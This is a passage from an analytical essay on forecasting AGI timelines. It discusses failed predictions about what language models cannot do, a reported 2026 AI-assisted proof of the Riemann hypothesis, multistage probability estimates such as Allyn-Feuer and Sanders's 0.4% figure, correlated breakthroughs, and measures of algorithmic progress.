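In January 2022 LeCun said that a language model could never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. "There's no text in the world I believe that explains this," he said, and he thought that even a "GPT-5000" would not learn it. GPT-4, released in March 2023, answered the question correctly. No text may have explained that exact case, but a great deal of text describes objects, tables and pushing, and the model could evidently combine what it had learned from that text. People do learn this from the physical world, as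 LeCun said, but he was wrong to think that a machine had to learn it the same way.

Reasoning is a less clear-cut case. In 2023 GPT-4 did only a little better than guessing on GPQA, a set of science questions designed so that people with doctorates in the field can answer most of them. Critics said that language models could not really reason. In 2024 OpenAI trained a model called o1 by giving it problems with checkable answers, letting it write out long chains of reasoning, and reinforcing the chains that led to correct answers. It scored about 70% on GPQA, roughly level with the experts.

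That advance could be called engineering rather than a breakthrough, since the underlying model was of the familiar kind and reinforcement learning was decades old. But the earlier approach of using more text and more computation might not have produced the same ability by 2024. If so, the critics were right that something was missing, though it was much easier to find than they had implied. The Chinese company DeepSeek reproduced many of the results by January 2025, and the reinforcement learning stage probably cost it only about $1 million in computation. This case counts more against the third premise of the breakthrough argument, about the speed of discovery, than against the first.

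The most recent example comes from mathematics. Terence Tao, a Fields Medalist, had followed AI closely and used it in his own research. One project in 2025 applied DeepMind's AlphaEvolve system to 67 problems. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), the system improved slightly on the best known result for 23 of them, matched it for 36 and fell short on 8. Tao concluded that models were very good at finding "low-hanging fruit" in long lists of problems. In the spring, according to the Ukrainian outlet Hvylya, he told Patel that "we don't have all the ingredients" to replace people at every intellectual task.

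In October 2026 Tao said that proving the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, would need a new kind of AI and new mathematics. He did not expect a proof before 2050, according to The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics*. The proof came 35 days later. A week before the announcement, the Metaculus forecast was still 2035, although not all Metaculus users keep their forecasts up to date, as Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*.

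Thirty-five days is very little time to invent a new kind of AI. Anthropic might already have had a method Tao didn't know about, but the simpler explanation is that methods like those he had seen were sufficient. He may have been right that new mathematics was needed, in which case existing AI helped to discover it.

### Whether AI can have an original idea

Originality has appeared on Hassabis's lists of missing abilities since January 2025, and more evidence emerged about it in 2026 than about any other item. It covers at least two abilities: finding a new idea that solves a known problem, and finding a new problem worth solving.

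The Riemann proof bears on the ability to find ideas. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced it on 20 November after working with the company's model, Claude. He released it as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and independent mathematicians confirmed the next day that several checkers accepted it (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*).

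Alpöge's letter about the proof, which Mowshowitz quotes at length, describes who contributed what. Alpöge chose the approach, which was to combine two ideas that had worked together in a simplified setting, and he guided the search to a comparable situation in the real problem. The argument derives from one by Sergei Stepanov, who had addressed a version of the hypothesis for function fields, number systems built from polynomials. Stepanov's argument relies on multiplicity, the number of times a function vanishes at the same point. Multiplicity is hard to find among the whole numbers because detecting it would be something like taking the derivative of a whole number.

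Alpöge and Claude looked for a replacement in chains of theta lifts, operations that carry highly symmetric functions from one setting to another. Each link imitates some multiplicity. Claude proposed that the chain should have $\sqrt{X}$ links for a weighted count of the primes up to $X$. Alpöge expected this one-line proposal to make mathematicians "fall out of their chairs". He wrote that Claude made tens of such contributions and far outpaced him near the end.

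This is strong evidence that a model can supply an important new idea. Alpöge works for the company that sells the model, but he had a strong reason to take credit for the idea himself.

In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (2026), Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, argued against the wider conclusions that people were drawing from the proof. He argued that current AI could not have found it without a brilliant mathematician to steer it. The work also relied on the proof assistant Lean and on a library of more than two million lines of formal mathematics that people had built over years. Medicine and business have nothing like either. He compared the result to Deep Blue's 1997 defeat of the chess champion Garry Kasparov, which did not generalise to much else.

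Marcus's point about checking is his strongest. A model can try thousands of approaches when a program rejects the bad ones, and Hassabis had said in January that code and mathematics would be easier to automate for this reason. The comparison with Deep Blue is weaker, because Deep Blue could only play chess, while the Claude models that do mathematics also write software and business plans. Marcus's point about human guidance is better supported, since Alpöge chose the approach, but Alpöge says Claude did much of the inventing after that.

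Marcus added that no new technique had yet come out of the Riemann proof, and Tao said mathematicians had "learned almost nothing mathematically" from it. If Alpöge's account is accurate, the proof contains new ideas, but people have not yet extracted them from 17 million lines of code. Tao's complaint is serious for mathematics as a human activity, but it is weak evidence that the model lacked originality.

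None of this shows that AI can find a problem worth solving. Bernhard Riemann posed the question in 1859, and a human chose to work on it in 2026. Hassabis had anticipated this kind of success when he told Kantrowitz that it "doesn't matter how many Erdős problems you solve", meaning the many questions left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. He wanted a breakthrough conjecture or a new theory of physics. Exame's *Demis Hassabis prevê IA com capacidades humanas em dois a três anos* (2026) explains his October version of the test, which is whether an AI with only the knowledge available in 1901 could arrive at Einstein's discoveries of 1905. Tao's *The mathematical sciences in an AI-enabled world* (2026) quotes a release in which Britain's Academy for the Mathematical Sciences predicted that people would remain essential not only for identifying promising questions but also for providing key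 ideas. Three weeks later, Claude was credibly providing some key ideas.

Whether AGI needs originality like Einstein's depends on the definition. Hassabis requires every cognitive ability that any human has shown. The definition "virtually any cognitive task as well as a human" is easier to meet, because hardly any human job includes inventing a theory of physics. Many jobs still require a person to notice, on a smaller scale, which questions matter, and models can be tested on that.

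### Ordinary research work

Epoch AI ran such a test in November 2026, using tasks from its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that, on every task, all six recent models tested fell short of the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. Staff graded the output by hand. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% of the standard and Fable 5.2 about 82%, although the two have roughly equal scores on Epoch AI's index of benchmark results.

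The kinds of failure are more informative than the averages. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and preferred their own output to better work by humans. Even the best available models could not reliably identify the interesting result in a short research project, although a model contributed a crucial step to the Riemann proof that same month.

Both findings can be true because the tasks differ in how a model learns that it has made a mistake. Lean immediately rejects a false step in a proof, but no program can reject a dull research idea, and a model that overrates its own work is a poor judge of its ideas. This suggests that models lack judgment when nothing outside them can check the answer, which is a different gap from most of those on the lists. It would explain several of the complaints, including Hassabis's about choosing questions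 and Mowshowitz's about misreading users.

The test is good evidence that the ability was missing in November 2026, but it doesn't show whether closing that gap takes a discovery. Settling for a first attempt sounds like a habit that training could change, and two Claude models did reach a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. Fable 5.2's lead of 17 points over a rival with similar benchmark scores also suggests that existing methods can improve this kind of work a good deal. But the training that produced o1 needed answers that a program could mark, so developers can't simply apply it to research taste. The test also reflects the standards of only one employer, Epoch AI.

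### How much the false alarms should count

The record of failed claims doesn't show that people who say AI needs a new idea are always wrong, partly because of how such a record forms. A claim enters it only when a machine does the supposedly impossible thing. Claims that still stand are left out, however old they are, so the record is little evidence of what proportion of claims fail. Long-term memory, for example, was on Hassabis's list of missing abilities in January 2025 and was still there in April 2026.

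The failed claims also all concerned problems whose answers can be marked right or wrong: LeCun's table, the GPQA questions and the Riemann hypothesis. Developers are very good at improving models on such problems. The surviving claims concern abilities such as learning on the job or choosing a good question, which have no agreed test. These claims may have survived because the abilities really are harder to develop, or because nobody can say what would refute them.

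NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) reports a claim that still stands and is fairly easy to test. Two days after the Riemann announcement, LeCun pointed out that no car could yet drive itself everywhere, although a 17-year-old can learn to drive in about 20 hours of practice. One reader replied that the 17-year-old already had 17 years of training. That is a reasonable answer to the claim about learning efficiency, but it doesn't address the continued absence of such cars.

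What the false alarms do show is that experts are bad at telling which abilities need a new idea. A forecaster should therefore put less trust in each item on a list, and this affects "something is missing" much less than it affects "several things are missing". Suppose that she has a list of five abilities and at first gives each a chance $p$ of 80% of needing its own discovery. After looking at the record she cuts this to 30%. If the five judgments are independent, the chance that at least one ability needs a discovery is

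$$1-(1-p)^5,$$

which falls from 99.97% to 83%. The chance that three or more do is

$$\sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}p^k(1-p)^{5-k},$$

which falls from 94% to 16%. (All these probabilities are invented for illustration.)

She can still be fairly confident that AI lacks something, as most of the researchers in the two surveys were. But the near-term odds in Davidson's table were low because several steps remained. The odds by 2036 were 0.8% with three steps left and 20% with one. If her five judgments tend to be right or wrong together, because they all rest on the same intuition about language models, the 83% chance that at least one ability is missing falls, and the 16% chance that three or more are missing rises. If the judgments were always right or wrong together, both chances would be 30%.

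## Whether the missing steps are independent

The odds in Davidson's table fall so fast because he multiplied the chances of separate steps as if they were independent. If success at one step makes success at the others more likely, the true odds are higher, sometimes much higher.

The boldest forecast that multiplies the probabilities of separate steps is a 2023 paper by Ari Allyn-Feuer, who then ran AI products at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders, then a research engineer at OpenAI. They entered it in a contest held by the foundation Open Philanthropy and estimated a 0.4% chance of "transformative AGI" by 2043.

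### Ten steps and a 0.4% chance

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders did not assume that the steps are independent. Each figure in their table is the chance that a step succeeds by 2043 if all the steps above it succeed.

| Group | Step | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% |
| Software | A way for AGI to learn faster than humans | 40% |
| Hardware | Running costs below $25 an hour for the equivalent of one person | 16% |
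| Hardware | Cheap, good robots in large numbers | 60% |
| Hardware | A massive increase in chip production and electric power | 46% |
| Sociopolitical | No derailment by regulation | 70% |
| Sociopolitical | No derailment by delay that AI itself causes | 90% |
| Sociopolitical | No derailment by war | 70% |
| Sociopolitical | No derailment by pandemic | 90% |
| Sociopolitical | No derailment by severe depression | 95% |

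The probabilities of the software and hardware steps multiply to about 1.1%. Multiplying that by the roughly 38% chance of avoiding every derailment gives 0.4%.

Their target is very demanding. Transformative AGI, as they define it, can do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, at human cost or less. A system that did every desk job but could not fit a boiler would not qualify, nor would a superhuman system that cost $1,000 an hour. Sanders said when discussing the paper that they would have given higher odds to AI as smart as humans, or to AI that doubled world output. AI that doubled world output would probably count as transformative AI, so their 0.4% for transformative AGI is not an estimate for transformative AI.

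The lowest figure, 16% for running costs, comes from an estimate of how much computing the brain does. They allowed about a million operations for each signal that arrives at a synapse, which puts the whole brain at $10^{20}$ to $10^{21}$ operations per second. They expected early AGI to need a similar amount, give or take several factors of ten. To supply that much computation for $25 an hour, chips and software together would have to improve at least 100,000-fold. Sanders later said he could be persuaded to cut the brain estimate by a factor of 10 to 100, which would raise the 16% by 10 to 20 percentage points but still leave the final estimate below 1%.

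The 40% for fast learning reflects the 2043 deadline. If the right algorithms arrive in 2038, AGI has only five years to learn nearly every job. A program can play millions of games of Go against itself overnight, because a computer can simulate the board and score the result. Nobody can simulate children learning to swim, so an AI swimming teacher might have to learn from real lessons in real time. Sanders pointed to self-driving cars, which had taken longer than teenagers to learn to drive, despite billions of dollars of investment.

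The 46% for chips and power already assumes that a world on its way to AGI would build factories and power plants far faster than the world of 2023 did. Without that assumption, according to the paper, the forecast would have been much lower.

### Which steps have moved since 2023

Developers have made a lot of progress on the first step, so a 60% chance of completing it in the remaining 17 years looks low. Sanders wrote in 2023 that the algorithms and data for AGI clearly did not exist yet. Since then, developers have trained models to reason at length, and Claude has supplied important ideas for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Even Hassabis, who thinks one or two breakthroughs are missing, expects AGI within about three years.

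The cost estimate looks worse. A language model performs roughly two operations per active parameter for each token, or short piece of text, it produces. A model with a trillion active parameters that writes 100 tokens a second therefore needs about $2\times10^{14}$ operations per second, about a millionth of Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's estimate for a brain. Existing models can't do every job, and people often run hundreds of copies at once on a hard problem. But it is hard to believe that writing a working operating system takes a tiny fraction of a brain's computation while the rest of human work needs nearly all of it.

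The evidence on learning speed is mixed. GPT-6 Astra learned the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 quickly, but those games run on a computer, and the doubts raised in the paper were mainly about slow, costly feedback from the physical world. Sanders had said in advance that he would take it as strong evidence for earlier AGI if, by 2030, self-driving cars could quickly learn the signs and rules of new countries. If self-driving taxis were instead common in the United States and rare elsewhere, his view would not change. In November 2026, LeCun said that no car could yet drive itself everywhere.

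Robotics has advanced less. Fable 5.2's better control of a simulated robot is not evidence about the price of a real one. None of the derailments has happened so far. If their risks are spread evenly up to the end of 2043, getting through the first three and a half years without one raises the chance of avoiding them all from 38% to about 44%.

To reflect these changes, the table's figures could be raised to 90% for algorithms and 60% each for fast learning and running costs, though these are illustrative guesses. Leaving robots and chips unchanged and using 44% for the derailments then gives about 4%. That is ten times the original result but still far below most current forecasts, so some of the disagreement must be about the method and not only about how far AI has come.

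### The multiple-stage fallacy

In August 2015 the election forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination, which Trump went on to win. Silver described six stages that Trump would have to survive and got 2% by assuming a 50% chance of surviving each, according to the passage reprinted in Hot Air's *Donald Trump's six stages of doom* (2015).

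Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, used this forecast as his example of what he called the multiple-stage fallacy, which he blamed on three habits. A forecaster commits the fallacy by listing many stages, giving each a probability, and multiplying them to get a tiny probability for something that may well happen.

When people estimate the chance of a later step, they don't condition enough on the earlier steps having succeeded. Yudkowsky suspected that Silver had pictured the Trump of August 2015 trying to collect delegates the following spring. Silver should have pictured a Trump who had already won the early contests, and asked what else must be true in that world. Yudkowsky thought that even forecasters who know to do this don't adjust enough, because an imagined surprise changes their minds less than one they have lived through.

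People also avoid probabilities near 1. For ten steps to have an even chance of all succeeding, each needs a probability of about 93%, and few forecasters would give that figure ten times for technology that nobody has built. If they give each step 80% instead, the chance that all ten succeed falls to 11%. A sceptic can lower the estimate further by listing more steps.

People also overlook alternative routes, so they multiply in the probability of a step that success doesn't require. Yudkowsky did not think this mattered much in Silver's case.

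One event can't prove that 2% was wrong, since things with a 2% chance sometimes happen, but Silver himself came to think it was too low. Kiwiblog's *How 538 got Trump wrong* (2016) quotes his admission that the early figures weren't based on a statistical model, and lists their rise from 2% in August to 5% in September and 12 or 13% in early January, before anyone had voted. MetaFilter's *We didn’t just get unlucky* (2016) quotes him as saying that something like 10 or 15% would have been entirely appropriate at the start. That corresponds to about 70% for each of the six stages, instead of 50%. An error of 20 percentage points is easy to make and hard to notice in any single stage, but over six stages it made the forecast five to seven times too low.

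### When multiplying is valid

Yudkowsky's other example was Jeff Kaufman's calculation of the odds that cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope of reviving them, will work. Yudkowsky called it "absolutely ridiculous and egregious". In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Kaufman (2016) pointed out that his probabilities were conditional, as a footnote had explained. For example, a cryonics company might fail because society collapses, so he had estimated only the chance that it fails while society survives. He had also looked for other routes to revival and found none that added more than 0.1% to the probability. He said he was not a motivated sceptic, because he had wanted cryonics to work and would have signed up if the result had exceeded a threshold he set beforehand.

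Kaufman conceded that conditioning on several imagined successes is very hard, and that people should trust such forecasts less for that reason. His first version also included so many catch-all categories that "other reasons" alone had a 75% chance of causing failure. But he defended the method in general because it makes a forecaster think about every step. He noted that businesses routinely use it to predict how many website visitors will buy something, and that it works much better than guessing the total.

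In the website comparison, a shop can count how many of the people who reached the payment page went on to pay. That fraction is already conditional on the earlier steps, because it excludes people who lost interest before reaching the page. A forecaster has no past cases in which someone invented AGI algorithms, so they have to imagine that this has happened and estimate the chance of the next step rather than measure it.

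The multiplication itself is never at fault. For any three steps $A$, $B$ and $C$, the chain rule of probability states that

$$P(A,B,C)=P(A)\,P(B\mid A)\,P(C\mid A,B),$$

where $P(B\mid A)$ is the probability of $B$ given that $A$ has happened. This holds whether or not the steps are independent. A wrong answer must come from a wrong input, or from including a step that isn't necessary. To say that a forecast "commits the multiple-stage fallacy" is therefore not yet an objection. The critic has to find the bad input.

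Allyn-Feuer and Sanders anticipated this criticism. They warned that any framework with ten factors is almost bound to produce low odds, but said that they had conditioned their probabilities properly and allowed for parallel routes. Some of their inputs do reflect this. For example, they raised the risk of engineered pandemics for a world close to AGI and lowered the risk of natural ones.

Other inputs don't seem to take enough account of the earlier steps. The 30% risk of derailment by war depends heavily on Taiwan, where TSMC made all of the most advanced AI chips. But by that step in the table, the world has already massively increased its chip production, probably in several countries, so a war over Taiwan would matter less. When a reader raised this, Sanders called it a great criticism and agreed that the estimate might have relied too much on where factories are now. The risk of depression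 starts from a rate of about 0.5% a year, close to the historical rate, although an economy in which AI is cheaply taking over most jobs would hardly be ordinary.

Whether a derailment prevents AGI by 2043 also depends on how early AGI would otherwise come. A war that holds up chip supplies for five years would prevent it if AGI was due in 2041, but not if AGI was due in 2032. Sanders acknowledged that the paper's derailment risks are high partly because its other estimates leave so little time to spare before 2043. So a forecaster who raises the software and hardware probabilities should also raise the probabilities of avoiding sociopolitical derailments. The 4% calculated above does not include that adjustment.

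Whether each step is necessary is a bigger problem. Better algorithms can make up for fewer chips, and very capable AI can make do with clumsier robots. Suppose that success requires the sum of five independent, normally distributed quantities to exceed its average. The chance that all five are above their own averages is $1/2^5$, or about 3%, but the sum has a 50% chance of exceeding its average because high values can offset low ones. Sanders replied to this comparison that the paper's probabilities were conditional. But even perfectly conditional probabilities give only the chance that every factor meets its own threshold, and a shortfall in one might not matter.

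### Easy worlds and hard worlds

Suppose AGI needs three more breakthroughs, and each has a 50% chance of arriving by some date. If they are independent, the chance that all three arrive by then is $0.5^3$, or 12.5%.

Now suppose that the forecaster doesn't know whether AI research is the kind of problem that yields to present methods. She thinks it equally likely that the world is "easy", in which case each breakthrough has a 90% chance, or "hard", in which case each has a 10% chance. Each breakthrough still has a 50% chance overall. But the chance of all three is

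$$\tfrac12(0.9^3)+\tfrac12(0.1^3)=\tfrac12(0.729+0.001)=0.365,$$

or 36.5%, almost three times as high.

The chain rule gives the same answer and shows where the difference comes from. The first breakthrough has a 50% chance. Once it arrives, the forecaster has good reason to think that the world is easy, so the second has an 82% chance. After two successes, the third has an 89% chance, and $0.5\times0.82\times0.89$ is 36.5%. A forecaster who assigned 50% to every step would make the mistake that Yudkowsky attributed to Silver.

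The gap widens as the list gets longer:

| Breakthroughs needed | All succeed, if independent | All succeed, in the easy-or-hard example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 25% | 41% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 36.5% |
| 5 | 3% | 30% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 17% |

These worlds are extreme, and a milder contrast between them has a much smaller effect. With a 70% chance per step in easy worlds and 30% in hard ones, the chance of three successes is only 18.5%. Someone who objects to a forecast because its steps are correlated should therefore say roughly how strong the correlation is.

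A link between the breakthroughs raises the chance that none arrives as well as the chance that all do. In the first version of the example, the chance that none of the three arrives rises from 12.5% to 36.5%, while the expected number stays at one and a half. Getting only one or two becomes less likely. The timeline distribution is therefore wider, with more probability on AGI coming soon and also more on its still being far away at the forecast date.

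### Many routes instead of many steps

Assuming independence can also make early AGI look too likely. Someone arguing for early AGI might list many routes to it, such as larger models, better reinforcement learning, simulated brains or AI that redesigns itself, and point out that only one has to work. If ten routes each have a 10% chance and are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is $1-0.9^{10}$, or about 65%. An enthusiast can raise the estimate by adding routes with modest-sounding chances, just as a sceptic can lower it by adding required steps.

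The routes may share an obstacle, though. Suppose there is an 80% chance that none of them can work, perhaps because they all need data that nobody can collect, and that otherwise each has a 50% chance. Each route still has a 10% chance overall, but the chance that at least one succeeds is now only 20%. So when steps or routes have a common cause, treating them as independent underestimates the chance of meeting every requirement and overestimates the chance that at least one alternative works.

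The statistician Andrew Gelman and a colleague made a related error in forecasting the 2016 presidential election. Their forecast allowed for correlated errors across states, but when they updated it with early-voting tallies, they assumed the errors in those tallies were independent. They therefore treated the tallies as separate pieces of evidence, although all of them might have been misleading in the same way. Gelman (2016) concluded that this was why their probabilities had wrongly come so close to 100%.

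One reader of Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's paper proposed a correction that has the same problem. The paper lists events that could delay AGI but none that could speed it up, so the reader added three: an international race to build AGI, an expensive AGI that makes the missing scientific discoveries, and an economic boom that greatly increases funding for the field. If each has a 5% chance of putting AGI back within reach by 2043, the total probability rises from 0.4% to about 14%. If each has a 1% chance, it rises to about 3%. Sanders said that including such events was very reasonable.

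The calculation shows that 0.4% is fragile, because even slight chances of rescue outweigh it, but the reader granted that this doesn't make 14% right. The 5% figures are as arbitrary as any in the original table, and a boom might not be enough if the world would otherwise miss the deadline by decades, as seems likely from the paper's own numbers.

### What would link the breakthroughs

Several causes could make AI breakthroughs arrive together. More computing power, talented researchers and money all allow more ideas to be tried on every problem at once. When investors lose interest, every line of research suffers.

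A single general method can also improve several abilities at once. Training on problems with checkable answers, which produced o1, improved performance in mathematics, science and programming, though a critic in 2023 might have listed these as separate gaps. Hassabis seems to expect something similar for the abilities on his list. AI that is good at research could also work on whatever is still missing, and each success would then directly raise the odds of the next.

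Probabilities describe what a forecaster knows, so the missing steps can also be linked through her reasoning. She may have based all her estimates on one belief, for instance that language models only imitate what they have read. If the first ability she thought impossible then appears, she has less reason to doubt the others, even if engineers would have to build each of them in a completely different way. This is especially likely to affect people who rely on a theory of what AI lacks.

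Some steps may nevertheless be close to independent. A better learning algorithm doesn't make a gearbox cheaper or an artificial fingertip last longer. As evidence that robot bodies are a separate problem, Sanders noted that many intelligent people around the world would gladly operate robots remotely for a dollar an hour, yet hardly any companies employ them to do so. If human intelligence at that price doesn't make today's robots worth using, human-level AI at the same price might not either. AI well beyond human level might get more out of poor hardware or design better hardware, so the steps aren't completely independent, although factories would still have to build the machines.

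Success on problems with checkable answers may likewise be weak evidence of success on problems without them. The models that fell short on Epoch AI's research tasks were already excellent at mathematics and programming. Another famous proof by a model would do little to raise the chance that models soon learn which research questions are interesting. If a forecaster's remaining steps are robot hands and research taste, multiplying the two probabilities without adjusting for dependence may be nearly right.

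Most lists will fall somewhere between these cases. In Davidson's table, three independent steps with a 20% chance each have a 0.8% chance of all being solved by 2036. Suppose instead that each step has a 65% chance in a quarter of possible worlds and a 5% chance in the rest. The average chance per step is still 20%, but the chance of solving all three rises to 6.9%, nearly nine times higher. Even the strongest link between the steps couldn't raise it above 20%, because the chance of solving them all can't exceed the chance of solving the least likely one. A forecaster with a good reason to give one necessary step a very low chance can therefore defend a very low forecast without multiplying the chances of several steps.

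## How many discoveries remain, and how fast they arrive

A forecast based on missing discoveries requires estimates of how many remain and how quickly researchers will make them. The number depends heavily on how the forecaster defines a discovery. The pace is somewhat easier to study, and the evidence from 2026 suggests that it has risen.

### Turning a list of insights into a date

The Median Group, a small research organisation, built an interactive model based on a list of the major insights in the history of AI. It defined an insight as a fundamental advance in understanding that lets a machine do more without using more resources. The group wanted to separate these advances from gains from extra computing power, because it did not think computing power alone would be enough. The user guesses what share of the necessary insights researchers already have, and the model converts that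 guess into a date.

A stripped-down version shows how such a calculation works. Suppose that researchers have found $N$ insights over $T$ years at a steady pace, and that these make up a share $f$ of all the insights AGI needs. The total is then $N/f$. Subtracting the $N$ already found and dividing by the pace, $N/T$, gives the remaining wait in years:

$$\frac{N/f-N}{N/T}=T\,\frac{1-f}{f}$$

Counting from the Dartmouth workshop of 1956, $T$ is 70.

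| Share of insights already found | Wait at the historical pace | Wait at twice that pace |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 210 years | 105 years |
| 50% | 70 years | 35 years |
| 80% | 17.5 years | 8.8 years |
| 90% | 7.8 years | 3.9 years |
| 95% | 3.7 years | 1.8 years |

The number of insights has dropped out of the formula, so a historian who lists 20 and one who lists 200 will get the same date if they agree on the share $f$. This helps because people will never agree on how finely to divide the history of a field. But the date now depends on $f$, which nobody can observe, and it is hard to imagine what evidence would distinguish 80% from 90%. A forecaster who thinks researchers have 90% of the insights expects AGI in the mid-2030s, while one who thinks they have 80% expects it in the mid-2040s.

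A forecaster who has no idea what the share is could instead treat every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely. The chance that researchers find the rest within $t$ years is then $t/(T+t)$, which for ten years is 10/80, or 12.5%. Sevilla and Erdil's formula gives the same result for a single discovery that people have sought since 1956. So the list of insights doesn't help her forecast when the rest will arrive unless she knows something about the share from another source.

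The formula also treats all insights as equally hard. If the last 10% are much harder than the first 90%, the wait will be longer than the table shows. The group's insights can include methods that only save computation, so a forecaster who added the missing insights to a trend model would count some progress twice.

### Newman's slow scenario

Steve Newman, a co-creator of the program that became Google Docs, reasoned from the number of breakthroughs per year. *Are we on the brink of AGI?* (Newman, 2025) describes the slowest and fastest paths to AGI that he could seriously argue for. He also posted the essay to LessWrong as *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* He defines AGI as AI that can cost-effectively replace people in more than 95% of economic activity. His slow path assumes no wars, other catastrophes or deliberate pause.

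On that path, making models larger no longer helps much. Reasoning models keep improving, but mostly on self-contained tasks with clear right answers. They don't learn the judgment needed for longer work, and agents lose track of their plans. Fixing these problems takes further breakthroughs on the scale of the transformer, the network design behind modern language models, and "we only get one of those breakthroughs every few years". AI makes the people looking for them about twice as productive but does not make the breakthroughs itself. By 2035, AI is as much a part of daily life as the smartphone and has disrupted some industries, but society as a whole has not changed drastically.

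For the fast scenario, Newman reasoned the same way with different numbers. He counted one major breakthrough, training on machine-generated chains of reasoning, in the roughly 22 months between GPT-4 and OpenAI's o3. He thought AGI needed several more, so getting there from o3 should take at least twice as long. That put AGI no earlier than the end of 2028, barring several lucky advances, and he thought even that date would require at least one breakthrough a year.

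If exactly three breakthroughs remained when he wrote and they had to come one after another, they would take 12 years at a rate of one every four years, five and a half years at one every 22 months, and three years at one a year.

Two readers questioned the slow rate. One thought that even a breakthrough every five years did not obviously push AGI beyond 2035. The other listed seven breakthroughs from the previous decade, including skip connections (which make very deep networks trainable), the transformer, learning from human feedback, chain-of-thought prompting and the training of reasoning models. At that rate, three more would take a little over four years. But anyone who counts seven past advances where Newman might count two or three should also count more than three still to come.

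Newman answered that he would not defend his vague idea of a breakthrough, or his "handwavy estimates" of how many breakthroughs AGI needs and how often they come. He hoped someone else would attempt a more rigorous analysis. His numbers are best understood as descriptions of two different futures. A forecaster who uses them in a formula will get a result that looks far more precise than the numbers are.

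Some of the slow scenario already looks wrong. In it, Newman imagined pundits still announcing the "Year of the Agent" well past 2030, but in November 2026 Claude coordinated more than 1,000 agents to write an operating system. The expectation that AI would progress faster on tasks with clear answers has held up better, judging by the models' results on Epoch AI's own research work. The essay also quoted a joke that AI might solve the Riemann hypothesis before it could reliably plan a weekend trip, and AI solved the hypothesis 22 months later.

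### A few large discoveries or many small ones

Counting the remaining breakthroughs is useful only if progress comes in a few large steps. If it comes from hundreds of small improvements, a forecaster would do better to extrapolate from past progress.

Researchers usually measure improvement in algorithms by how much less computation a newer model needs to match an older one. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, dealt with the main practical difficulty, which is that models soon get nearly everything right on any given test, so old and new models rarely have useful scores on the same one. They put models and tests on one scale. In a model of this kind, the expected score is

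$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-a(C-D)}},$$

where $C$ is the AI model's capability, $D$ is the test's difficulty and $a$ is how sharply the test separates weak models from strong ones. An AI model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Tests that overlap in time link the scores of models that never took the same test.

One estimate puts algorithmic progress at about sixfold a year, which is somewhat higher than earlier estimates but broadly consistent with them. After three years at that rate, a developer could match an old model with about 1/216 of the computation. The source of the gains can't be inferred from this figure, because a sixfold gain could come from one discovery or from 37 separate improvements that each raise efficiency by 5%.

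In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, December 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer offers better evidence on that question by comparing models' pretraining loss. This measures how well a model compresses text after the first stage of training, and lower is better. It does not depend on the second stage, reinforcement learning, so it separates the contributions of the two stages. *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports the figures for four OpenAI models, along with their scores on AECI, Anthropic's index of many benchmarks.

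| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 had the same pretraining loss, so the 15.5-point gap between them on this index came almost entirely from what OpenAI did after pretraining. GPT-4.5 had much better pretraining but still scored below o1. Anthropic's best models gained about 13.6 points a year up to early 2026. At that rate, the gain from training models to reason was equal to more than a year of ordinary progress.

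Epoch AI tested whether AI progress had accelerated. On three of its four measures, two separate trends fit best, one for older models and one for reasoning models, which started with a jump and then improved two to three times as fast. The fourth measure showed no acceleration. Epoch AI also warned that several things changed in the same few months: developers trained with more reinforcement learning, models began to write out their reasoning, and companies used more computation on each answer. The arrival of reasoning models could therefore count as one breakthrough or three.

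The faster trend after the jump matters as much as the jump itself, because it suggests that a large discovery makes smaller improvements possible, which then account for much of the total gain. The step from GPT-4o to o1 added 15.5 points, and the step from o1 to o3, which needed no new idea that outsiders know of, added another 6.5. Claude Sonnet's score also rose from 130 to 133 to 140 across versions 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, although IT之家 reports that their losses were almost identical.

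AECI favours problems with checkable answers, where reinforcement learning helps most, so these figures probably exaggerate how much the new training improved AI in general. Still, they suggest that when models are getting steadily better at something, such as long programming tasks, the trend is a better guide than a guess about missing discoveries. Counting missing discoveries makes more sense for an ability that has barely improved while everything else has, which may be true of learning from months of experience.

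Counting has also become harder because companies now keep their discoveries secret. Claude Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above Anthropic's earlier trend in 2026, about five months' worth of progress. Anthropic pointed to a research advance but withheld the details. IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* reports co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than $10^{26}$ operations in training, less than outsiders had assumed, and that much of the recent progress came from better algorithms. A list drawn from published papers would miss these advances and could make discovery seem to be slowing when it was speeding up.

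### Whether AI is speeding up its own development

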